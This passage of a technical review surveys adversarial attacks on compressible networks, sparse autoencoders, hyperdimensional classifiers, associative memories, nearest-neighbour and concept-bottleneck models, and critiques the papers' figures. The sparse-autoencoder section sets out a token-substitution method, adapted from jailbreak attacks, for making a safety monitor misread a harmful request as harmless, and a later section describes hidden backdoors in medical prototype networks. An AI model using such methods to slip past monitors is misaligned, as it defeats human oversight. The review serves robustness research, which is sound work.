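To test the argument, Barsbey and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with a penalty that favoured a few dominant directions. They held the Frobenius norm fixed so that the penalty couldn't simply shrink the weights. As the network became more compressible, its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The successful perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the embedding more, relative to its original size.

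Making other networks compressible, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, also made them easier to attack. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the compressible networks were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over to a new task when the researchers trained a compressible encoder on CIFAR-100, froze it and added a new classifier for CIFAR-10.

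Another test used universal perturbations, which are single changes that mislead a network on many images. Compressible networks became vulnerable to these. Increasing the size of the weights alone made networks easier to attack one image at a time but didn't make them vulnerable to universal perturbations. This supports the proposed mechanism, because an attacker could exploit a dominant direction on any image.

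These results apply to networks that rely on the same few neurons or directions for every input. A network can instead activate few units for each input but use all of them across the dataset. Ahmad and Scheinkman encouraged this by favouring units that had not been active recently, though equal activity doesn't guarantee that the weights are spread equally. The evidence on sparsity in general is mixed. Barsbey and colleagues cite work by Feng and others in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity reduced it.

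### Sparse readings of a language model

With language models, researchers usually leave the dense activations in place and translate them into sparse features for people to read. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Given the model's activation vector $h$ at some layer, it computes a long vector of feature strengths $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

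The function $\phi$ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat h$ is close to $h$. For Llama 3 8B, an autoencoder can rewrite a vector of 4,096 numbers using a dictionary of about 131,000 features. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

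A safety monitor could use these labels to detect harmful requests. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an attacker could change the labels by replacing or adding a single token. They measured the similarity of two texts by the share of their strongest features that they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z_1)\cap I_k(z_2)|}{k}$$

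$I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features. The attacker tries to minimise this set's overlap with the original text's set in an untargeted attack, or to maximise its overlap with an unrelated text's set in a targeted one. The unrelated text might be a harmless request when the original is harmful.

The overlap changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Li and colleagues adapted a method that others had developed for making chatbots answer harmful requests:

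1. Compute the gradient of a smooth loss, based on the feature strengths before $\phi$ sets any to zero.
2. Use the gradient to list promising replacement tokens.
3. Try a sample of them on the real model and autoencoder, and measure the actual overlap.
4. Keep the best one and repeat, for 10 rounds in an untargeted attack or 30 in a targeted one.

Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text in some cases. These results are averages over every position where the attacker could change or add a token, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do better.

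Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features with the lowest activations, many of which may never respond to any input. They could also switch off features with clear, consistent labels.

Even ordinary rewording changed which features were strongest. The researchers had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, these versions kept only 66% to 73% of the original's strongest features. But the synonyms never switched off any of the five most active features that Li and colleagues tracked, so a monitor that relies only on the strongest features would be less affected by rewording. Some of the loss may be legitimate, because synonyms rarely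 mean exactly the same thing and some features may respond to particular words.

For their attacks, Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes a sentence's meaning only slightly, but adding "not" can reverse it. Their texts were only about 5 to 30 tokens long, so a single token was a substantial part of the shortest ones.

### A fragile reading or a fragile model

Li and colleagues checked whether the attacks had changed the model's own representation by training linear probes on its dense activations. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. After the attacks, the share of texts in which they missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points in eleven of the twelve tests.

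The model's activations therefore largely kept their broad meaning while the sparse reading changed, so the reading is fragile even though the model may be robust. A monitor that relies on the reading could miss a harmful request that the model still represents as harmful and could act on. An attack can also change the model's own activations, in which case an accurate reading reflects the change.

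The same distinction matters when researchers use sparse autoencoders to study attacks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacks on image classifiers activated many more dictionary features. Some of that increase could come from the autoencoder's response to unusual activations, and the number of active features alone can't show how much.

The probe results don't show that dense readings are more robust than sparse ones. Li and colleagues designed their perturbations to attack the autoencoder, not the probes. Each probe also counts as robust if its one yes-or-no answer stays the same, while the overlap measure depends on a whole set of features. To compare the two readings fairly, researchers would need to attack both directly, with the same number of token changes, and use both to detect the same property.

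## Do very long random codes and stored patterns resist attack?

Hyperdimensional computing reduces accidental overlap between codes by making them extremely long, whereas sparse coding does so by leaving most components at zero. It represents each symbol, pixel position or class by a hypervector, a random code of thousands of components that each equal +1 or −1. Unrelated hypervectors almost never resemble each other, and a hypervector stays recognisable after many of its components have changed. Engineers value the method for small devices because it uses little energy and tolerates faulty memory.

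Other systems store whole patterns or the features of every training image. All of these designs label an input by its similarity to a stored entry, so an attacker has to make the input resemble the wrong entry.

### Computing with random codes

The cosine of two hypervectors $u$ and $v$ with $D$ components is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_i u_i v_i$$

If both codes are random, each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cosine then averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. With 10,000 components, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the chance of a cosine above 0.05 is less than one in a million.

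Two operations, binding and bundling, combine simple codes into complicated ones. Binding multiplies two hypervectors component by component. The result resembles neither and can stand for a pair, such as a position and the brightness there. Bundling adds several hypervectors and keeps only the sign of each component. The result resembles all of them, so it can stand for a set.

Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, used both operations to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST:

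1. Draw a random code $P_i$ of 10,000 components for each of the 784 pixel positions.
2. Make a code $V_b$ for each of the 256 brightness levels. Start from a random code for black and flip about 20 more components at each level, so that neighbouring levels have nearly the same code and black and white have unrelated ones.
3. Bind each pixel's position code to its brightness code, and bundle the 784 results into one image code.
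4. Bundle the codes of all training images of a digit into a class code.
5. Encode a new image in the same way, and choose the class whose code differs from it in the fewest components.

### Damaged codes and altered images

Flipping a fraction $p$ of a code's components lowers its cosine with the original to $1-2p$, so flipping 10% lowers it to 0.8. Random flips also shrink the code's similarity to every class by the same factor on average, which usually preserves the ranking. For example, an image code might have a cosine of 0.30 with the correct class and 0.25 with the runner-up. After 10% of its components flip at random, the cosines are about 0.24 and 0.20. If the two class codes are unrelated, the gap of 0.04 has a standard deviation of only about 0.0085, so the correct class almost always still ranks first.

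An attacker who could choose which components to flip would need far fewer flips. Each flip of a component where the image code agrees with the correct class but not with the runner-up narrows the original gap of 0.05 by 0.0004, so flipping 125 of the 10,000 components is enough to close it.

An attacker normally changes the image, not the code. To see what the encoder does with such a change, leave out the steps that keep only signs. The code of an image $x$ is then $S(x)=\sum_i P_i\otimes V_{x_i}$, where $\otimes$ stands for binding. Codes for different positions are nearly at right angles, so when the system compares two images, only pixels at the same position contribute much:

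$$\frac{1}{D}\,S(x)\cdot S(x') \approx \sum_i\left(1-\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{255}\right)$$

The classifier therefore roughly measures how much the new image's pixels differ, on average, from those in each digit's training images. A longer code makes this measurement more precise because accidental overlaps shrink, but it doesn't make the result harder to change.

The encoder spreads a change to one pixel over many components, in the same pattern that represents that pixel in the class codes, so the effect doesn't average out. If all 784 pixels matter equally, changing every pixel in the direction that favours the wrong class has 784 times the effect of changing one. Random changes of the same size partly cancel, so they typically have only $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the effect.

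A hyperdimensional classifier that encodes pixels directly can fail even without an attacker. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) reports that adding noise to images made such a classifier predict only a few classes. The paper argues that the codes themselves tolerate flipped bits, so it proposes encoding topological features of the image instead of raw pixels.

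### Attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers

Yang and Ren's attacker could submit images and receive the label and the distance to each class code, but did not know the codes. The attack was a genetic algorithm that kept six altered copies of an image, favoured those closest to a wrong class, blended them and randomly changed pixels on or near the digit. Once the label changed, it moved each altered pixel back towards its original value as far as it could while keeping the wrong label.

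The attack succeeded on 78% of 2,000 digit images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The median number of queries was below 5,000 for every digit class. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image. It typically altered about 100 pixels, and the largest change to any pixel was usually between 0.3 and 0.8 of the brightness range. Studies of MNIST commonly allow at most 0.3, so the 78% isn't comparable with results for neural networks under that limit.

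The classifier also performed poorly before the attack. When it broke ties in the bundling at random, it labelled about 70% of test images correctly every time, 15% almost never, and the rest only sometimes. In the paper's most striking example, changing nine pixels made the classifier label a 6 as a 2. That 6 appears to be one of the images with unstable labels, which are easier to attack.

Yang and Ren tried two defences. After they added the 2,000 attacked images to the training set, the classifier still misclassified about half of them. After they drew new random codes and rebuilt the classifier, it misclassified fewer than 10%. But both tests reused images made for the old classifier, and an attacker could run the attack again on the new one. Because the attack trimmed each perturbation until it barely worked, its success may also have depended on accidental overlaps in one set of random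 codes. Yang and Ren suggest switching between several classifiers at random. As with random resizing, an attacker could respond by searching for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws.

Other studies also found the weakness but did not measure it much better. *HDTest* (2021) generated about 400 adversarial digits per minute by repeatedly mutating images and checking their distance from the class codes. It reports that retraining on these images strengthens the classifier. Earlier attacks had targeted images and audio, and *Adversarial Attack on Hyperdimensional Computing-based NLP Applications*, by Zhang, Wang and Jiao, targeted text applications such as spam detection. Later defences included detectors trained on attacked inputs, but a detector is another classifier that an adaptive attacker can target.

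Some claims of resistance rest on the difficulty of computing a gradient. A gradient attack needs the slope of the classifier's output, regardless of how the classifier was trained, so *HDXplore* (2021) is mistaken in stating that such attacks can't apply to hyperdimensional classifiers because their training doesn't solve an optimisation problem. The sum above has a slope almost everywhere, so an attacker could use it as the smooth substitute in BPDA. *RES-HD* (2022) presents hyperdimensional computing as resilient to attack when used to diagnose machine faults, and describes FGSM and an iterated version of it. On a classifier with rounded codes, those attacks are informative only if they include such a substitute or transfer well from another model.

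*Late Breaking Results* (2023) makes the most favourable comparison with neural networks. It describes a hyperdimensional system for detecting network intrusions that was on average 12.90 times as robust to hardware bit flips as a deep network. The system's inventors made this comparison themselves, and the bit flips were random rather than chosen by an attacker. There appears to be no large, independent comparison under adaptive attacks and equal budgets. The available evidence shows that these classifiers can be fooled, but not whether they are more or less robust than a neural network of similar accuracy.

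### Patterns at the bottom of an energy landscape

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns of +1s and −1s as low points of an energy function. To recall a pattern, it starts from a damaged version and changes one component at a time whenever this lowers the energy. Dense associative memory makes the valleys around the stored patterns sharper by raising a power $n$. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, writes the energy of a state $x$ with $N$ components as

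$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{N^{n-1}}\sum_{\mu}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}x_i\Big)^n$$

Here $\xi^\mu$ is stored pattern number $\mu$, and the inner sum measures its overlap with the state. Suppose a state's overlap is 60% of the maximum with one pattern and 30% with each of ten others. With $n=2$, as in the classic network, the ten weaker matches together contribute 2.5 times as much as the strong one. With $n=10$, the strong match contributes about 100 times as much as the ten weaker ones together. A high power therefore suppresses interference, and the number of patterns the network can store grows roughly as $N^{n-1}$.

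Gaikwad also gives a bound on deliberate damage during recall. If the patterns are well separated and the starting state is close enough to the right one, an adversary may corrupt a fraction $\rho$ of the components in every sweep through the network, provided that

$$\rho < \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{n}-\frac{2(n-1)p}{N^{n-1}}$$

where $p$ is the number of patterns. With $n=3$ and few patterns, the limit is about one sixth. The claim that recall then reaches the stored pattern looks too strong. The proof says that each sweep leaves at most $1-\alpha$ times the previous errors plus $\rho N$ new ones, which lets the errors settle at $\rho N/\alpha$, or nearly half of all components when $\rho$ is close to the limit. In any case, the bound concerns corruption of the memory's state, and an attack on a classifier changes its input.

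### From features to whole digits

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, turned this kind of memory into an MNIST classifier. It has 2,000 learned memories, each with a weight for every pixel and every class. For an image with pixel values $v_i$, the score of class $\alpha$ compares the energy with that class switched on and off:

$$Y_\alpha=\tanh\Big[\beta\sum_\mu \big(F_n(u_\mu+\xi_\alpha^\mu)-F_n(u_\mu-\xi_\alpha^\mu)\big)\Big]$$

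$$u_\mu=\sum_i \xi_i^\mu v_i-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}\xi_\gamma^\mu$$

The function $F_n(x)$ equals $x^n$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the score responds. When $n$ was 2 or 3, the trained memories stored features shared by several digits. When $n$ was 20 or 30, most memories were prototypes, each resembling a whole digit. The error rate on ordinary test images stayed between 1.44% and 1.80%.

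To attack the classifiers, Krotov and Hopfield followed the gradient from each image towards the classifier's second choice until the label changed. With a low power, the result looked like the original digit with a little speckle. With a power of 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint copy of the other digit over it. If this holds generally, a person would hesitate over those images too. But the evidence is example images without measured perturbation sizes, and following the gradient doesn't necessarily find the smallest change that alters the label.

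Krotov and Hopfield then tested 10,000 attacked images from each classifier on all the others. The classifier with $n=30$ correctly labelled 97% of those made against the classifiers with $n=2$ and $n=3$. This result measures only transfer, not robust accuracy. Transfer was also harder because the perturbations stopped one step past the boundary, although they did transfer between the two low-power classifiers. Nearly all the images made against the $n=30$ classifier fooled it, as the procedure guaranteed, so the title's claim depends on whether people would accept the new labels, which Krotov and Hopfield did not test with a panel.

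A theoretical study offers a reason why prototypes might help. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, considered a network that has to recover one hidden pattern from many noisy examples of it. The attacker replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starting state with components from a single example. For interactions of order 4, which corresponds to $n=4$, recovery succeeds in the setting they simulated if

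$$\varepsilon < \frac{a^{1/3}}{a^{1/3}+1}$$

where $a$ grows with the number of examples. The limit is one third at $a=1/8$, one half at $a=1$ and two thirds at $a=8$. Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. When each example only faintly resembles the hidden pattern, as features do, being drawn to an example means getting the wrong answer. When the examples are prototypes, each one is close to the hidden pattern, so the same attack leads to the right answer. But this model has only one pattern to recover. As Thériault and Tantari note, describing an attack that turns one class into another would need at least two.

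Later work hasn't established that dense associative memories resist adaptive attacks. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still listed the link between the power $n$ and resistance to attack as a subject for research. *Robust Bidirectional Associative Memory via Regularization Inspired by the Subspace Rotation Algorithm* (2025) called robust recall under adversarial conditions "unresolved". *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) proposes a memory that restores stored patterns from damaged versions. It doesn't choose a class, so even if it is robust, that wouldn't show how well a classifier with a high $n$ resists attack.

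### Voting by the nearest training examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and labels a new input by a vote among the $k$ closest. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel applied this method to the internal features of a neural network, searching for neighbours in every layer. They hoped that if an attack changed the network's final answer, the input's neighbours in other layers would have labels that disagreed with it. On MNIST images attacked using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, their system had 54.9% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for the plain network.

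The vote changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) attacked the system through a smooth approximation and reduced its accuracy to 17.44% with a smaller budget of 0.2. *AdvKnn* (2019) obtained gradients from a differentiable component that approximates the neighbour search.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, built a simpler version. They took the features from one layer, the third, and let the 75 nearest training images vote. For MNIST, they measured the average Euclidean change needed to alter the answer:

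| Features | Accuracy, no vote | Change needed, no vote | Accuracy, with vote | Change needed, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 1.47 | 98.70% | 2.11 |
| Adversarially trained network | 94.70% | 2.91 | 97.26% | 3.04 |
| Autoencoder | – | – | 95.09% | 3.07 |
| Raw pixels | – | – | 94.57% | 3.14 |

The vote seems to help the ordinary network, but it adds only 0.13 to the distance for the adversarially trained one, where it more clearly improves clean accuracy. The attack needed the largest change to fool a comparison of raw pixels, so on this test the learned features improved accuracy but somewhat reduced robustness. Comparing raw pixels works tolerably on centred digits but badly on most photographs, so this robustness is hard to carry over to photographs.

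The two sets of distances also come from different attacks. Finding the smallest change that alters a vote of 75 neighbours is intractable, and Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that their attack probably missed it. The error can be large. A network trained against max-norm attacks seemed very robust under the gradient attack, but an attack that used only the predicted labels found changes averaging about 2.0 on the first 100 images. The same check on two of the other models found no such gap. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) later searched for smaller changes.

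For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner report an average distance of 2.30 for their best model, more than four times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. An average distance can't be compared with a leaderboard's robust accuracy.

They also constructed a version with a proof. It uses only the single nearest neighbour, and an encoder that can't increase the distance between any two inputs. Let $a$ be the distance from an image's features to the nearest stored example of its own class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Moving the features by $r$ raises the first distance to at most $a+r$ and lowers the second to at least $b-r$. The answer therefore can't change while

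$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}$$

Since the encoder doesn't stretch distances, the same limit applies to the change in the image. On MNIST, this certified 80% of test images against changes of length 0.5 and 36% against changes of length 1.

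## Do human-named concepts and prototypes resist attack?

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole embeddings, whose components may not mean anything to a person. Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model in 2020, which classifies an input using human-named concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, the first stage scores a fixed list of attributes between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for "red beak" and 0.3 for "striped wing". The second stage predicts the species from these scores alone. It usually works like the last layer of an ordinary classifier, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a score $s_k$ for each species $k$, but its input is the list of concept scores $c(x)$ instead of the embedding.

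The second stage receives only the listed visible properties, so the hope is that an attacker must change how the bird looks to change the predicted species. But the red-beak detector is itself a deep network and may rely on invisible textures. An attacker could then lower the red-beak score without making the beak look any less red.

Detectors often don't rely on the part of the image that their names suggest. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe two tests of this. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced each concept and found irrelevant background among them. Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still gave scores for some of the hidden concepts. The scores can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem called leakage. For example,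 a red-beak score of 0.8 instead of 0.7 might reflect a background in which one species is common. The second stage would use that information, which an attacker could alter.

### Pixels, generators and concept scores

Researchers have attacked concept models in three places, and a result in one place doesn't carry over to the others:

- The pixels. The attacker adds a small perturbation to the photograph, as in the usual definition of an adversarial example.
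- The latent space of an image generator. A generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and a small shift of the vector changes the picture smoothly. No pixel budget applies, so a person may notice the change.
- The concept values. The attacker edits "red beak" directly, either in the classifier's bottleneck or in a concept layer inside a generator, which then draws a different bird.

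Editing the bottleneck measures how much concept error the second stage can tolerate. It is not a realistic attack in itself, because someone who can overwrite numbers inside a running classifier could also overwrite its answer. An attacker who controls only the pixels still has to make the detectors produce that error.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked the pixels but left the label alone. Write $f(x)$ for the model's final answer. Their attacker looks for

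$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} G\big(c(x),\,c(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)$$

where $G$ counts how many of the targeted concepts cross the threshold that separates "present" from "absent". An erasure attack removes concepts that were present, an introduction attack adds absent ones, and a confounding attack does both at once. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same three categories.

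One example is a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The attack raises the model's score for bone spurs on the femur to a very high value without changing the grade. A doctor who trusts the explanation might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have. A defence that monitors only the grade wouldn't detect the attack.

Sinha and colleagues found that concepts were easier to manipulate after joint training than after sequential training. In sequential training, the detectors learn the concepts first, and the second stage then learns to predict the label from their fixed outputs. In joint training, both stages learn together, which improves label predictions but makes the concepts less accurate. The researchers suggest that the pressure to predict the label creates false correlations between concepts and classes, which an attacker can use.

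Their defence combines adversarial training with a compromise between the two schedules. The detectors train alone for the first half, and then the whole model trains at a lower learning rate. They report that the defence improved robustness on a synthetic dataset, bird images and the X-rays. As with the image tokenizers, the protection comes from training the detectors on attacked images.

### How far the concepts have to move

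Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, asked how much the concept scores must change before the label does. For a linear second stage, the answer has a formula. Let $m = s_y - s_t$ be the lead of the correct species $y$ over a wrong species $t$. The smallest change that removes the lead is

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|^2}\,(w_t-w_y), \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|}$$

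Suppose that species A's score is three times the "red beak" value and species B's score is four times the "striped wing" value. If those values are 0.8 and 0.3, A leads by 2.4 to 1.2. The difference between the two weight vectors has length 5, so the smallest change to the concept values that produces a tie has length 1.2/5 = 0.24. It lowers "red beak" to about 0.66 and raises "striped wing" to about 0.49. A slightly longer change makes the model output species B. If 0.5 separates present from absent, the concept values still indicate a red beak and unstriped wings after the predicted species changes.

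Sridhar calls the length of the smallest such change, over all wrong species, $\rho$, and defines the attackability score as

$$A = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

(plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The bird in the example has an attackability of about 4.2. The experiments used a ResNet-18 encoder and 15 species from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. The standard model's average attackability was 2.196, which corresponds to a change of 0.46. That is less than half the range of a single attribute, or about 0.026 per attribute if spread over all 312.

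To increase this distance, Sridhar added a stability term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{stability}} = -\log(1+\rho^2)$$

The term falls as $\rho$ grows, so training favours second-stage weights that put the boundaries between species further away. These are some of the results, with the distance computed from the average attackability:

| Strength of the term | Distance | Attackability | Accuracy |
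|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |

The abstract reports a distance of over 4,200 together with an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but the two figures come from different settings. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points at the setting that produced a distance of 4,249.58. At the setting Sridhar recommends, 0.083, accuracy fell by 2.0 points and the distance was 14.30.

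The largest distances can't be correct as measurements of $\rho$. Every attribute score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores are at most $\sqrt{312}\approx 17.7$ apart. If a model gives two birds different labels, replacing one bird's scores with the other's changes the label, so no bird can be more than 17.7 from a different answer. A distance in the thousands would mean that the model names the same species for every bird, and its accuracy on 15 species would then be far below 61.6%. Even a distance of 14.30 would mean fully reversing about 204 of the 312 attributes. The sudden jump between 0.079 and 0.083, which Sridhar describes as a phase transition, may therefore come from how the score was computed.

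The stability term also does not protect the weakest part of the system, the concept detectors. It depends on the annotated concepts and the second stage's weights, so it does not train the detectors to stretch small pixel changes less. Sridhar argues that a larger distance between concepts makes pixel attacks harder, but, as with codebooks, this depends on how much the detectors stretch those changes. If they stretch them up to 50-fold, the standard model's distance of 0.46 guarantees safety only against pixel changes shorter than 0.0092. The paper's only pixel evidence is two albatross photographs, one perturbed with PGD and one with noise. Both changed the standard model's answer but not the regularised model's. A fair test would run strong pixel attacks on the whole test set.

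### The same attack with and without a bottleneck

Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks raised accuracy under weak to moderate attacks, especially after sequential training. Sinha and colleagues found the concepts fragile. Both findings can be true, because an attack can change a model's concepts without changing its label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that the two groups measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues counted correct labels, while Sinha and colleagues counted changed concepts and required the label to stay the same.

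Zhang and colleagues compared two classifiers built on the same ResNet-50. The standard one predicts the label directly from the embedding. The other, a post-hoc bottleneck, converts the already trained network's embedding into concept scores and predicts the label from those. The test images came from a generator trained on CUB-200-2011, with an added layer of 15 named concepts that the researchers could change before the generator produced each bird image. They kept only images on which both classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct, so each classifier started at 100% accuracy.

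They then ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss through the generator and the classifier together. One version changed the generator's latent vector, and the other changed its concept values:

| Attack | Budget | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept values | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

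The bottleneck did better against latent attacks and worse against concept attacks. If the test used 200 images, as the paper's other experiments did, the three-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance, but the 15.5-point gap in the second row probably isn't.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new target. The experiment supports the second claim only weakly, because the attacker never directly manipulated the classifier's own concept scores. Both classifiers received pictures from the same altered generator, and the one with a bottleneck changed its answer more often. Some of the new answers may be right, because a bird redrawn with a different beak and wings may no longer belong to the original species, and nobody checked the new pictures.

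### Random changes and certificates

The bottleneck's advantage against latent attacks did not appear under random changes. Adding random noise with a budget of 0.05 to the latent vector changed 27.1% of the standard classifier's answers and 31.4% of the bottleneck's. Flipping five of the 15 concepts at random changed 77.7% and 80.1%, respectively. The bottleneck was slightly worse at every strength tested, though only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

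A model that does worse under random noise but better under attack is unusual. The bottleneck may be less sensitive to perturbations in the worst direction, or Auto-PGD may have been less effective at finding that direction. A gradient-free attack would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only Auto-PGD.

They also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a more stable one by a vote. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to its input many times, classifies every noisy copy and outputs the most common answer. Write $p_A$ for the probability of that answer, $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise. No change shorter than

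$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the winner gets 90% of the votes, the runner-up gets 10% and $\sigma$ is 0.1, then $R$ is about 0.128. Since the software estimates the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

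In latent space with $\sigma=0.1$, the smoothed standard classifier kept 81.7% of the original answers, with an average radius of 0.1034. The smoothed bottleneck kept 77.2%, with a radius of 0.0918. For concept values, smoothing takes a vote over random flips, and the certificate gives the number of flips guaranteed not to change the answer. On the birds, this number averaged below 0.01 for both classifiers, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one changed concept. Smoothing did raise both classifiers' accuracy under attack. Under latent attacks at 0.03, accuracy rose from 8% to 16.5% for the standard classifier and from 23.5% to 33.5% for the bottleneck.

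### When the classes are easy or hard to tell apart

On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes with 18 attributes, flipping five attributes changed fewer than 1% of either classifier's answers. The task was too easy to show a difference between the designs, so Zhang and colleagues added ten classes that resembled the original ones. With a ResNet-50, latent noise of 0.3 changed 8.01% of the standard classifier's answers and 6.10% of the bottleneck's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help particularly when classes are similar.

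Their own test with another network, DenseNet-161, contradicts this. With the same number of similar classes and the same noise, the standard DenseNet changed 6.68% of its answers and the bottleneck version changed 9.95%. So whether the bottleneck helps can depend on the underlying encoder, even when the classes and the list of concepts stay the same.

Longer lists of concepts didn't help consistently either. With 27 concepts, ten random flips changed 9.42% of the standard classifier's answers and 9.29% of the bottleneck's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 2.65% and 3.11%. Ten flips are a smaller share of 36 concepts than of 27, so the drop doesn't show that a longer list is safer.

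None of these experiments included pixel attacks, and they tested only bottlenecks added to networks that were already trained. Zhang and colleagues note that their results cannot replace a standard robustness test. It is therefore still unknown whether a network trained with a bottleneck from the start classifies more images correctly under AutoAttack than an ordinary network of the same size.

### Classifying by resemblance to example parts

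Prototype-part networks explain themselves with pictures instead of words. During training, the network collects embeddings of small image parts, such as the wing of one particular bird. To classify a new photograph, it compares the photograph's parts with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The user sees which part resembled which prototype. In ProtoViT, a version built on vision transformers, the similarity between a prototype $p$ and an image part $z$, each made of up to four patches, is a sum of cosines:

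$$S(p,z) = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k\cdot z_k}{\|p_k\|\,\|z_k\|}$$

The highest possible score is 4. As with nearest neighbours, parts are compared by their embeddings, so two parts with similar embeddings may not look alike to a person.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, demonstrated this by making a bird classifier explain itself with cars. They took a trained ProtoViT and exploited the step that ties each prototype to a real photograph:

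1. Run a collection of car photographs through the encoder.
2. For each bird prototype, find the car part with the most similar embedding.
3. Replace the prototype with the embedding of that car part.
4. Retrain the network briefly, so that the weights of the last layer suit the new prototypes.

With the best of three encoders, accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. With the other two, it fell from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. One manipulated network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by its eye's resemblance to a car headlight (a similarity of 3.23 out of 4).

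This attacker changes the model, not the input, so the result doesn't measure robust accuracy. The classifier unsurprisingly still worked, since the procedure chose car parts whose embeddings were close to the originals. The picture shown to the user changed most. A prototype's picture is therefore a poor guide to what its embedding responds to, and a reassuring explanation is not evidence that the network uses the features a person would.

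Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, here a small patch in a corner of the image. They retrained the network on images with the patch and the opposite label while controlling how much the active prototypes changed. In a disguised attack, the explanation stays nearly the same when the patch changes the diagnosis. In a "red herring" attack, the explanation shows misleading evidence for the new diagnosis.

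Depending on the encoder and dataset, the disguised attacks changed 74.6% to 91.0% of diagnoses on average, and the red herrings changed 77.9% to 97.3%. The highest rate was for the most vulnerable encoder on skin lesions, where the red herring didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Inspecting the prototypes wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because their pictures come from images without the patch.

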